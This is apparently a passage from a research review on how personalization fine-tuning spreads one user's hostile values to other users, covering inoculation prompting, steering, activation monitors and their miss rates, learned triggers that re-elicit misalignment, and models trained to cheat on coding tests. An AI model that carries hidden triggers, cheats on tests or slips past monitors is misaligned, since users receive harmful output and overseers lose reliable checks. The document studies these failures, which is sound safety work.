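Drake and Eberstadt got a much stronger result from inoculation prompting than the table suggests. They trained rank-32 adapters for their 32-billion-weight Qwen assistant on insecure code, and told the model during training that somebody had requested the code as a legitimate security exercise. Misaligned answers to the eight questions fell from 4.75% to zero. With two other seeds, they fell from 5.1% and 5.5% to zero out of 800.

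The adapter also wrote less insecure code once the prompt was removed. About 10% of its coherent code was insecure after inoculation, compared with about 28% after ordinary training. That drop is a bonus for someone who wants to get rid of insecure code, but it would be a failure for Martin, because about two thirds of the narrow behaviour he asked for would have disappeared along with the spread.

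The company could try to use this to limit the model's contempt to conversations about the group. It could train with an instruction such as "this user wants agreement about the group", leave the instruction out when Martin asks for a recipe, and put it back when he mentions the group. This would require a reliable way to detect the topic, and the model would have to show no contempt when the instruction is absent. Dubiński and colleagues found that misalignment can return in response to prompts that merely resemble the one used in training, and *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) concludes that inoculation makes a behaviour rarer by default but doesn't make it inaccessible.

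Using the same instruction for a whole dataset can also hide traits the user wants everywhere. If all of Martin's conversations included the instruction, the model might give him the short answers he prefers only when the instruction is present. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) proposes inoculating only the examples that contain the unwanted trait and training on the rest with ordinary prompts. This suits Martin's history well, since the company would have to label only a few dozen conversations.

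Inoculation prompting may not work at all for contempt. The method relies on a prompt that can bring out the unwanted behaviour before training, and a safety-trained assistant refuses to write hate speech even when instructed to. In one of Riché and colleagues' set-ups, the training data combined hate speech with writing in capital letters, and inoculation prompting failed to stop the model from learning the hate speech.

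Their alternative replaces the prompt with an adapter. They train one adapter purely on the unwanted trait, using unrelated data, then freeze its weights and keep it attached while they train a second adapter on the real data. Because the first adapter already supplies the trait, the second can fit the real data while learning less of it. They then discard the first adapter. This worked on the hate speech. Averaged over the nine set-ups, it also gave the best combinations of keeping one trait and suppressing the other, though the uncertainty is wide and the advantage over the older methods may be small. The versions that suppressed the unwanted trait most strongly tended to keep less of the wanted one.

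This method suits Ruth's case well. The company could train a throwaway adapter on conservative opinions, attach it while her own adapter learns from her conversations about country music, and then discard it. Martin's case is harder because his contempt is wanted on one topic and unwanted on the others. A throwaway adapter that supplied contempt for everybody would probably also keep his own adapter from learning contempt for the group he despises, so it would have to supply contempt for everybody except that group.

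### Steering the wrong way

Preventive steering tries to keep an adapter from becoming evil by pushing the model toward evil during training. An experiment by Drake and Eberstadt suggests that the direction of the push matters a great deal. They trained Qwen models on bad medical advice while pushing them away from evil, by subtracting the persona direction from the activations throughout training. After they removed the push, 28.4% of the larger model's answers were misaligned, compared with 19.2% after training without a push. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the rate rose from 24.2% to 49.7%. A random push of the same size left the rate at or below the no-push level in both models, and the results held for three seeds each. These were full fine-tuning runs, so they don't directly show how an adapter would behave.

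The likely reason is that the weights compensate for what the researchers add or subtract. Suppose predicting the bad advice takes 5 units of the evil direction. If the researchers subtract 2 units during training, the weights have to supply 7, and all 7 remain when the subtraction stops. If they add 5 units, the weights don't have to supply any.

Drake and Eberstadt also tried deleting the persona direction instead of pushing against it. At every training step, they set the activations' component along that direction to zero in a band of late layers, and they restored normal operation afterwards. Anything the weights add along the direction has no effect during training, so compensating for the deletion brings no benefit. With adapters trained on insecure code, 2.0% of coherent prose answers were misaligned, compared with 5.1% when a random direction was deleted. The share of insecure code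 was 8.0%, compared with 10.4% for the random direction, so the narrow skill mostly survived.

The paper explains the contrast differently. It suggests that the persona is a shortcut for learning insecure code, so blocking it makes the model find another way. With openly bad medical advice, it suggests that the persona is part of the solution, so resistance makes the model rely on it more. The two experiments can't show which explanation is right because they differ in both the intervention and the data. Martin's sneers are open, like the medical advice, so under either explanation a company should be wary of pushing his adapter away from contempt.

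### Changing the shared model instead

All these methods require work for every customer. An independent researcher instead tried altering the base model a single time, so that any adapter trained on it later would spread the trained value less to other topics.

The procedure ran for five rounds on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen assistant. In each round, the researcher trained a new adapter on bad medical advice, froze it, and then trained the base model to answer general prompts as the original assistant would while the adapter was attached. To do this, the base model had to learn to cancel the adapter's effects outside medicine. It also had to keep answering as it always had when the adapter was detached.

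Before the first round, an adapter trained on bad medical advice made 26% of general answers misaligned. After the fifth round, a new one made 11% misaligned. Harmful answers about medicine fell less, from 56% to 46%.

The benefit carried over to adapters trained on other subjects. With risky financial advice, misalignment on general questions fell from 50.9% to 26%, while bad answers about finance stayed at about 90%. With extreme sports, it fell from 21.5% to 8.9%, and the narrow behaviour was again preserved. This is close to what a personalization company would want, because the customer's adapter still learns its topic and the company has to add the protection only once. But a good deal of misalignment still spread beyond the topic, the experiment covered one small model, and its author calls it a proof of concept. A company would also have to retrain its existing adapters, because they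 fit the old weights.

A company can also train a module from the start to affect only one topic. *PALETTE* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes small adapters that let an authorized professional, such as a vaccine researcher, ask about one dangerous field. During training, each adapter must reproduce the original model's activations on all other prompts, including the forbidden ones most likely to get past the model's refusals.

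Authorizing one topic still reduced some refusals on others. On an 8-billion-weight Llama model, authorizing chemistry reduced refusals of biosecurity questions from 93% to 75%, although refusals of cybersecurity questions didn't fall. Authorizing cybersecurity reduced refusals of generally harmful requests, such as those involving violence or hate, from 99% to 85%. A company will probably find it even harder to confine a value that it has to infer from a customer's ratings than a permission that it designed, with labelled examples on both sides of the boundary.

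### Checking a million adapters

Since no method removes the spread entirely, the company would want to test the finished adapters. Asking each adapter hundreds of questions and having a judge score the answers is expensive. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper check that uses the model's activations instead of written answers.

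The monitor uses seven directions found in the original model, for honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, openness to correction, sycophancy and confidence. It runs 115 neutral prompts through the fine-tuned model and measures how far the model's average activations have moved along each direction. A statistical model fitted to earlier training runs converts the seven measurements into a predicted rate of misaligned answers, and the monitor raises an alarm if the prediction exceeds 6%.

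The researchers tested the monitor on 468 checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) from runs on three datasets that were new to it. It missed 4 of the 217 dangerous checkpoints (1.8%) and raised false alarms for 5 of the 251 safe ones (2.0%).

Suppose a company applies the monitor to a million adapters, of which 1,000 are bad, and gets the same error rates:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
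|---|---|---|
| 1,000 bad adapters | 982 | 18 |
| 999,000 good adapters | 19,980 | 979,020 |

Only about one in 21 flagged adapters is bad, because good adapters far outnumber bad ones. If the company deleted every flagged adapter, nearly 20,000 customers would lose a harmless one. It makes more sense to run the 800-answer test on the flagged adapters, which would take about 17 million answers, compared with 800 million for testing every adapter.

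The false-alarm figure may be too high for finished adapters. All five false alarms came from runs that became dangerous later in training, and the monitor raised none in the 12 runs that stayed safe. But 12 runs is a small sample. Even a monitor that wrongly flagged a fifth of all harmless adapters would have a 7% chance of raising no false alarms in 12 runs.

The figure for missed adapters is more likely to be too low. In another test, on extreme-sports advice, the monitor missed 6.2% of the dangerous checkpoints, which would mean 62 bad adapters in the example. It missed every dangerous checkpoint on a larger Qwen model that it wasn't fitted to. Refitting it to that model reduced the misses to 16.4%, or 164 bad adapters, so the company would need to refit the monitor whenever it changed the base model. The monitor also failed when the model was already misaligned before fine-tuning began.

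These counts depend on what the monitor treats as bad. An adapter that gives misaligned answers 4% of the time passes as safe. Ruth's might too, because none of the seven directions concerns politics and her assistant's opinions about prison reform needn't be harmful or dishonest. The monitor is more likely to flag Martin's adapter if his contempt has become general. If it has spread only from the group he despises to one or two others, 115 neutral prompts may not reveal it, and the company would have to ask his assistant about those groups directly.

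## Models that change their behaviour according to the user

A company that doesn't want to test a million adapters could instead train one policy on everyone's preferences and give it a signal that identifies the user, such as a name or a user embedding. Martin's contempt is then stored in the same weights that produce everyone's responses. It stays out of other users' responses only if the policy has learned to restrict it to responses where his signal is present.

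Poddar and colleagues give the policy the same embedding z that their reward model uses. During training, they draw values of z at random from the common distribution and reward the policy according to what a user with that z would prefer. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (2024) places the embedding in front of the prompt, like a few extra words that don't correspond to any text. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) contrasts conditioning on an embedding with adding information about the user to an ordinary model's prompt. Training with an embedding changes the policy itself, so it acts differently for different users.

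### A learned switch in place of a separate file

| | Private adapter on a frozen model | One policy with a user embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Holds, because nobody else's assistant loads Martin's weights | Holds only as far as the policy has learned to tell users apart |
| Narrowness | Depends on training | Depends on training |
| Reversibility | Deleting the adapter restores the original model | Deleting the embedding leaves the trained weights as they are |

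With a shared policy, Martin's ratings almost always affect other users' responses, because the ratings change weights that every user's responses depend on. The company can only aim to keep these effects too small to matter.

If the company deletes Martin's embedding, his assistant can use a default one, but its responses still come from weights trained on his ratings. Poddar and colleagues also train their policy on random embeddings, so it can learn to give responses that suit users with preferences like Martin's, whether or not he is still a customer. To restore the original behaviour, the company would have to return to the old weights, and everyone else would lose their personalization too.

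Martin's ratings can also affect the default behaviour that strangers get. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* uses every comparison twice in training, once with the user's own identifier and once with an identifier of zero, which stands for an unknown user. On most subjects the majority outweighs Martin, but if hardly anyone else rates responses about the group he despises, his few dozen ratings could be most of the training data on that subject.

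Narrow changes in behaviour are harder to achieve with a shared policy than with an adapter. An adapter that only Martin loads has to learn to recognise when he is talking about the group, but a shared policy also has to learn to recognise who is talking.

### Poisonous fish and insecure code

Dubiński and colleagues (April 2026) provide the closest evidence on learned switches, though their switches were features of the prompt, not user embeddings. In one experiment, they generated fish recipes that each contained a poisonous ingredient, and safe recipes without fish. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of the two, then asked it the eight standard questions, both in their usual form and in a version related to fish or the sea.

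When poisonous recipes made up 20% of the training mixture, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. When a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. The rate was 4.3% for a prompt about making money quickly in the maritime industry and 1.4% for one about choosing historical guests for a seafood dinner. Conditional misalignment is misalignment that appears only when the prompt resembles the harmful training data or its framing.

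A second experiment mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. GPT-4o's misalignment rate on the standard questions stayed below 0.4% even when 90% of the examples were insecure code. The researchers then made the same questions resemble the coding data by adding an instruction to fill in a template and write the answer as a Python string. The rate rose to 22.3% with 20% insecure code and was only slightly higher, at 25.0%, with 90%. GPT-4.1's rates were higher, at 31.2% with 20% insecure code and 43.3% with 90%.

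These results also matter for private adapters, because Martin's history is a mixture too. An adapter trained on it could pass every general test and still become broadly hostile when a question resembles his conversations about the group. Interleaving, which did best in Kaczér and colleagues' comparison, also mixes data, so its low rates on general questions could hide the same problem.

Training on harmless data afterwards worked better. After GPT-4o was trained only on insecure code, further training on 10,000 ordinary conversations reduced its misalignment to nearly zero on the standard questions and to 0.41% with the Python instruction.

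### Triggers that nobody chose

In the fish experiment, the model learned the switch without being given one explicitly. Inoculation prompting provides an explicit switch by adding a request for the bad behaviour during training and removing it afterwards. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with an instruction to be malicious and evil. The resulting models also gave misaligned answers under harmless instructions such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". The same instructions had no such effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on models trained on secure code.

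Answer formats and instructions can also act as triggers. One dataset mixed 3,000 ordinary examples with 90 questions that asked for an unusual answer format and had answers matching Hitler's biography, such as Wagner for favourite composer. GPT-4.1 models trained on this dataset called themselves Hitler in 31% of responses when asked for their name in that format. The researchers trained ten more models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In nine of them, the behaviour almost disappeared without the instruction but rose to nearly 100% with it. It also appeared at substantial rates with the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

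These failures varied widely. With the instruction "When roleplaying, be funny!", some of the models never claimed to be Hitler, while others did so up to 90% of the time. After training with a differently worded instruction, only prompts very close to it brought the behaviour back. A company therefore can't infer from one successful switch that the next will work.

The claim that the control in the original insecure-code experiment was harmless also needs correcting. GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching looked safe on the standard questions, but 7.1% of their answers were misaligned when the researchers presented those questions as material for a class. For GPT-4o, the rate was only 0.3%.

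Misalignment can depend on who wrote the training responses. In a test with deliberately wrong trivia answers, GPT-4.1 was misaligned 21.6% of the time under the exact inoculation prompt when trained on another model's responses, and 11.6% when trained on its own. After training on its own responses, similar or opposite prompts had no effect. This is mildly encouraging for Martin, whose history consists largely of his own assistant's responses, but the same change didn't help a Qwen model.

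### A switch with no prior meaning

Words such as "roleplaying" already have associations, which may be why related prompts trigger the behaviour. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (September 2026), O'Brien, Young and colleagues tried a trigger with no existing associations. They added a new token to the vocabulary of a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model and trained the model on 300 million tokens of documents about AIs that misbehave in a special mode marked by this token and behave well outside it. Then they fine-tuned the model on risky advice, with the token in the prompt.

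When they left the token out, the model gave risky advice in 21% of its answers on the training topics and was misaligned in 17% of cases on other tests. A comparison model without the special documents reached 49% and 41%. The switch therefore removed more than half of the spread. But some ordinary English words brought much of it back:

| Mode named in the prompt, without the new token | Risky advice on training topics | Misalignment on other tests |
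|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 17% |
| Sandbox | 38% | 27% |
| Simulation | 43% | 33% |
| Quarantine | 51% | 37% |

Before the model was fine-tuned on risky advice, the same four prompts had almost no effect. "Quarantine", the nearest in meaning to the new token, restored roughly the rates of the comparison model. Ordinary inoculation prompting worked about as well as the new token on the other tests and better on the training topics.

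A further experiment used reinforcement learning to reward the model for giving dangerous advice and following detailed formatting instructions at the same time. The formatting instructions became a partial trigger, even though the token was always present and could have served as the trigger. The same could happen with a policy trained on Martin's ratings. His embedding always appears with his spelling, favourite subjects and way of phrasing questions, and training may attach the contempt to any of these traits, which other people share.

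### Whether this counts as containment

There is a good case that the switches worked. The model trained on fish recipes gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions at any mixture the researchers tried, and it did as well as the original GPT-4o on a test of truthfulness. If those ordinary questions represent other users, nearly all of those users would get a normal assistant. Nobody had to label the dangerous recipes or tell the model what they had in common.

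However, the switch responded to surface features. Someone bored on a fishing trip could trigger it without asking for anything like a poisonous recipe, and an instruction never to adopt a character could bring one out. Dubiński and colleagues also found the familiar range of harmful advice, extreme views and deception on topics unrelated to the training data. If such a switch misfires, a user whose signal resembles Martin's could therefore get general hostility, which even Martin never asked for, as well as a bad fish recipe.

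How serious this is depends on who receives the response. In Martin's own assistant, a switch that confines most of the hostility to conversations about the group is a real improvement. A private adapter would expose other users to none of it, so for them an 8.7% rate on a harmless question is a bad failure of isolation. The company might not notice the failure, since the standard questions don't mention fish.

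### Making the switch more precise

Better training can make a switch follow its intended signal more closely. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, trained two small models to cheat on coding tests under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant". The models cheated just as often under other prompts. The researchers then added a penalty:

loss on the examples under the training prompt + KL(original model, trained model) under the default prompt

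Kaczér and colleagues' KL penalty discouraged change on the training examples, which often prevented learning. This penalty lets the model change under the training prompt and discourages change under the default one. Cheating under other prompts fell from 69.5% to 10.7% in a Qwen model and from 87.1% to 24.5% in a Llama model, while cheating under the training prompt stayed about as common or rose slightly. A company could use the same penalty to preserve its default user's responses while it trains on Martin's, but with cheating rates of 10% to 25% under other prompts, the isolation is still far from complete.

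With reinforcement learning, a similar penalty cut cheating from between 42% and 55% to at most 0.2%, including under the training prompt. This is ideal for getting rid of cheating, but if a company trained on Martin's scores this way, he might no longer get the behaviour he asked for.

*Don't Inoculate Everything* uses contrasts instead of a penalty. The researchers made the unwanted behaviour depend on a password, and included examples of good behaviour with wrong passwords. In all six set-ups, even the most effective wrong or slightly altered password produced much less of the unwanted behaviour than the right one. They suggest a company could delete the password from unauthorized users' requests before the model receives them.

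Consistency training tries to stop a model from changing its behaviour in response to a trigger. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three models trained on reckless sports advice with an inoculation prompt. The models were almost never misaligned without the prompt, but their misalignment rates with it were 28.9% to 40.4%. The researchers collected each model's own responses without the prompt, then trained the model to give those responses when the prompt was present. Fewer than 200 examples per model reduced the triggered misalignment by 96% to 100%. Training on 200 general instructions reduced it much less.

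The repair also worked on wordings that weren't in those examples. For sports advice, paraphrases and indirect versions of the trigger produced at most 3% misalignment. For medical and financial advice, the only notable failure was a blunt request to be malicious and evil. But somebody has to know the trigger, or something close to it, before training. In a personalized policy, the company also wants Martin's switch to keep working for Martin, so it would have to apply the method only to other users' embeddings.

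A removable adapter may leave fewer switches. Riché and colleagues compared inoculation prompts with their throwaway adapters, which supply the unwanted trait during training, and found that the adapters left fewer and much weaker unexpected triggers. Versions with learned gates, which control how strongly an adapter is applied to each input, left more triggers than the plain version. A gate is itself a learned switch, so this result fits the general worry about such switches.

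### When the signal is a user embedding

A name is a poor trigger for user-specific behaviour, because anyone can type it and many other customers are called Martin. An embedding assigned by the system should work better, because users can't produce it by mentioning a fishing trip or a quarantine. Other users' data can also serve as the wrong passwords, giving the policy many examples of how to respond when the user isn't Martin.

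Similar users have similar embeddings, which lets these systems learn about a person from a few choices. It could also let a value learned from one user affect the model's behaviour with similar users. Li and colleagues found that harmful training has more effect on prompts that are closer to the training data in the model's internal space, and the same could be true of users.

In a simple model, the strength of the contempt is w·z, where z is the user's embedding and w is a list of numbers that training adjusts. All embeddings have length 1. Ruth, the country fan who votes left, likes the same short answers and plain style as Martin, so their embeddings have a cosine similarity of 0.8. Training on Martin's ratings requires w·z to be 1 for him. The shortest such w is his own embedding, which makes w·z 0.8 for Ruth, or 80% of the strength for Martin.

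If Martin's embedding is (1, 0) and Ruth's is (0.8, 0.6), a better solution is w = (1, −4/3), which gives him 1 and her 0. Training favours this w only if Ruth has rated responses about the group, and she has probably never mentioned them. Her ratings of recipes and songs don't show whether she shares his contempt for the group.

Zhao and colleagues trained 120 models under different system prompts and found that a behaviour spread further beyond the training prompt when that prompt left the model's internal state close to its default. Distance from the default correlated with confinement to the training prompt at 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in the other. Poddar and colleagues' method keeps most users' embeddings near the average by penalizing those that set a user apart. If embeddings behave like system prompts, this penalty would make Martin's contempt more likely to spread.

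No published study appears to have tested whether a user embedding keeps one person's objectionable values from affecting the model's responses to other users. A company could train its policy with and without users like Martin, the same experiment that is missing for hypernetworks, and compare how the two versions respond to everyone else. It should start with the people whose embeddings are closest to those of the users it left out. Users chosen at random would mostly have distant embeddings, so testing only them could miss an effect on closer users.

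### Stored memories with fixed weights

A company could avoid learned switches by storing what it knows about Martin as text instead of changing the weights, but that doesn't guarantee containment. In *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (January 2026), Guo, Guo and colleagues gave five models harmless memories from users' past conversations and then asked them harmful questions. The rate of harmful responses was 15.8% to 243.7% higher than without memories, depending on the model and the memory system. GPT-4o's rate rose from 14.5% to between 24.5% and 29.3%, with only three memories supplied for each question.

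The memories seem to have made harmful requests look legitimate. In one example, an assistant that knew a user hiked treated a dangerous request as a question about campfires. The effect was strongest when the memories and the request shared a theme. Isolation and reversibility are easy here, because the company can keep each user's memories separate and delete them. Narrowness fails, because an innocent fact about someone's life changes what the assistant will help with. The study used only harmless memories, so it doesn't show how a year of Martin's sneers would affect the assistant.
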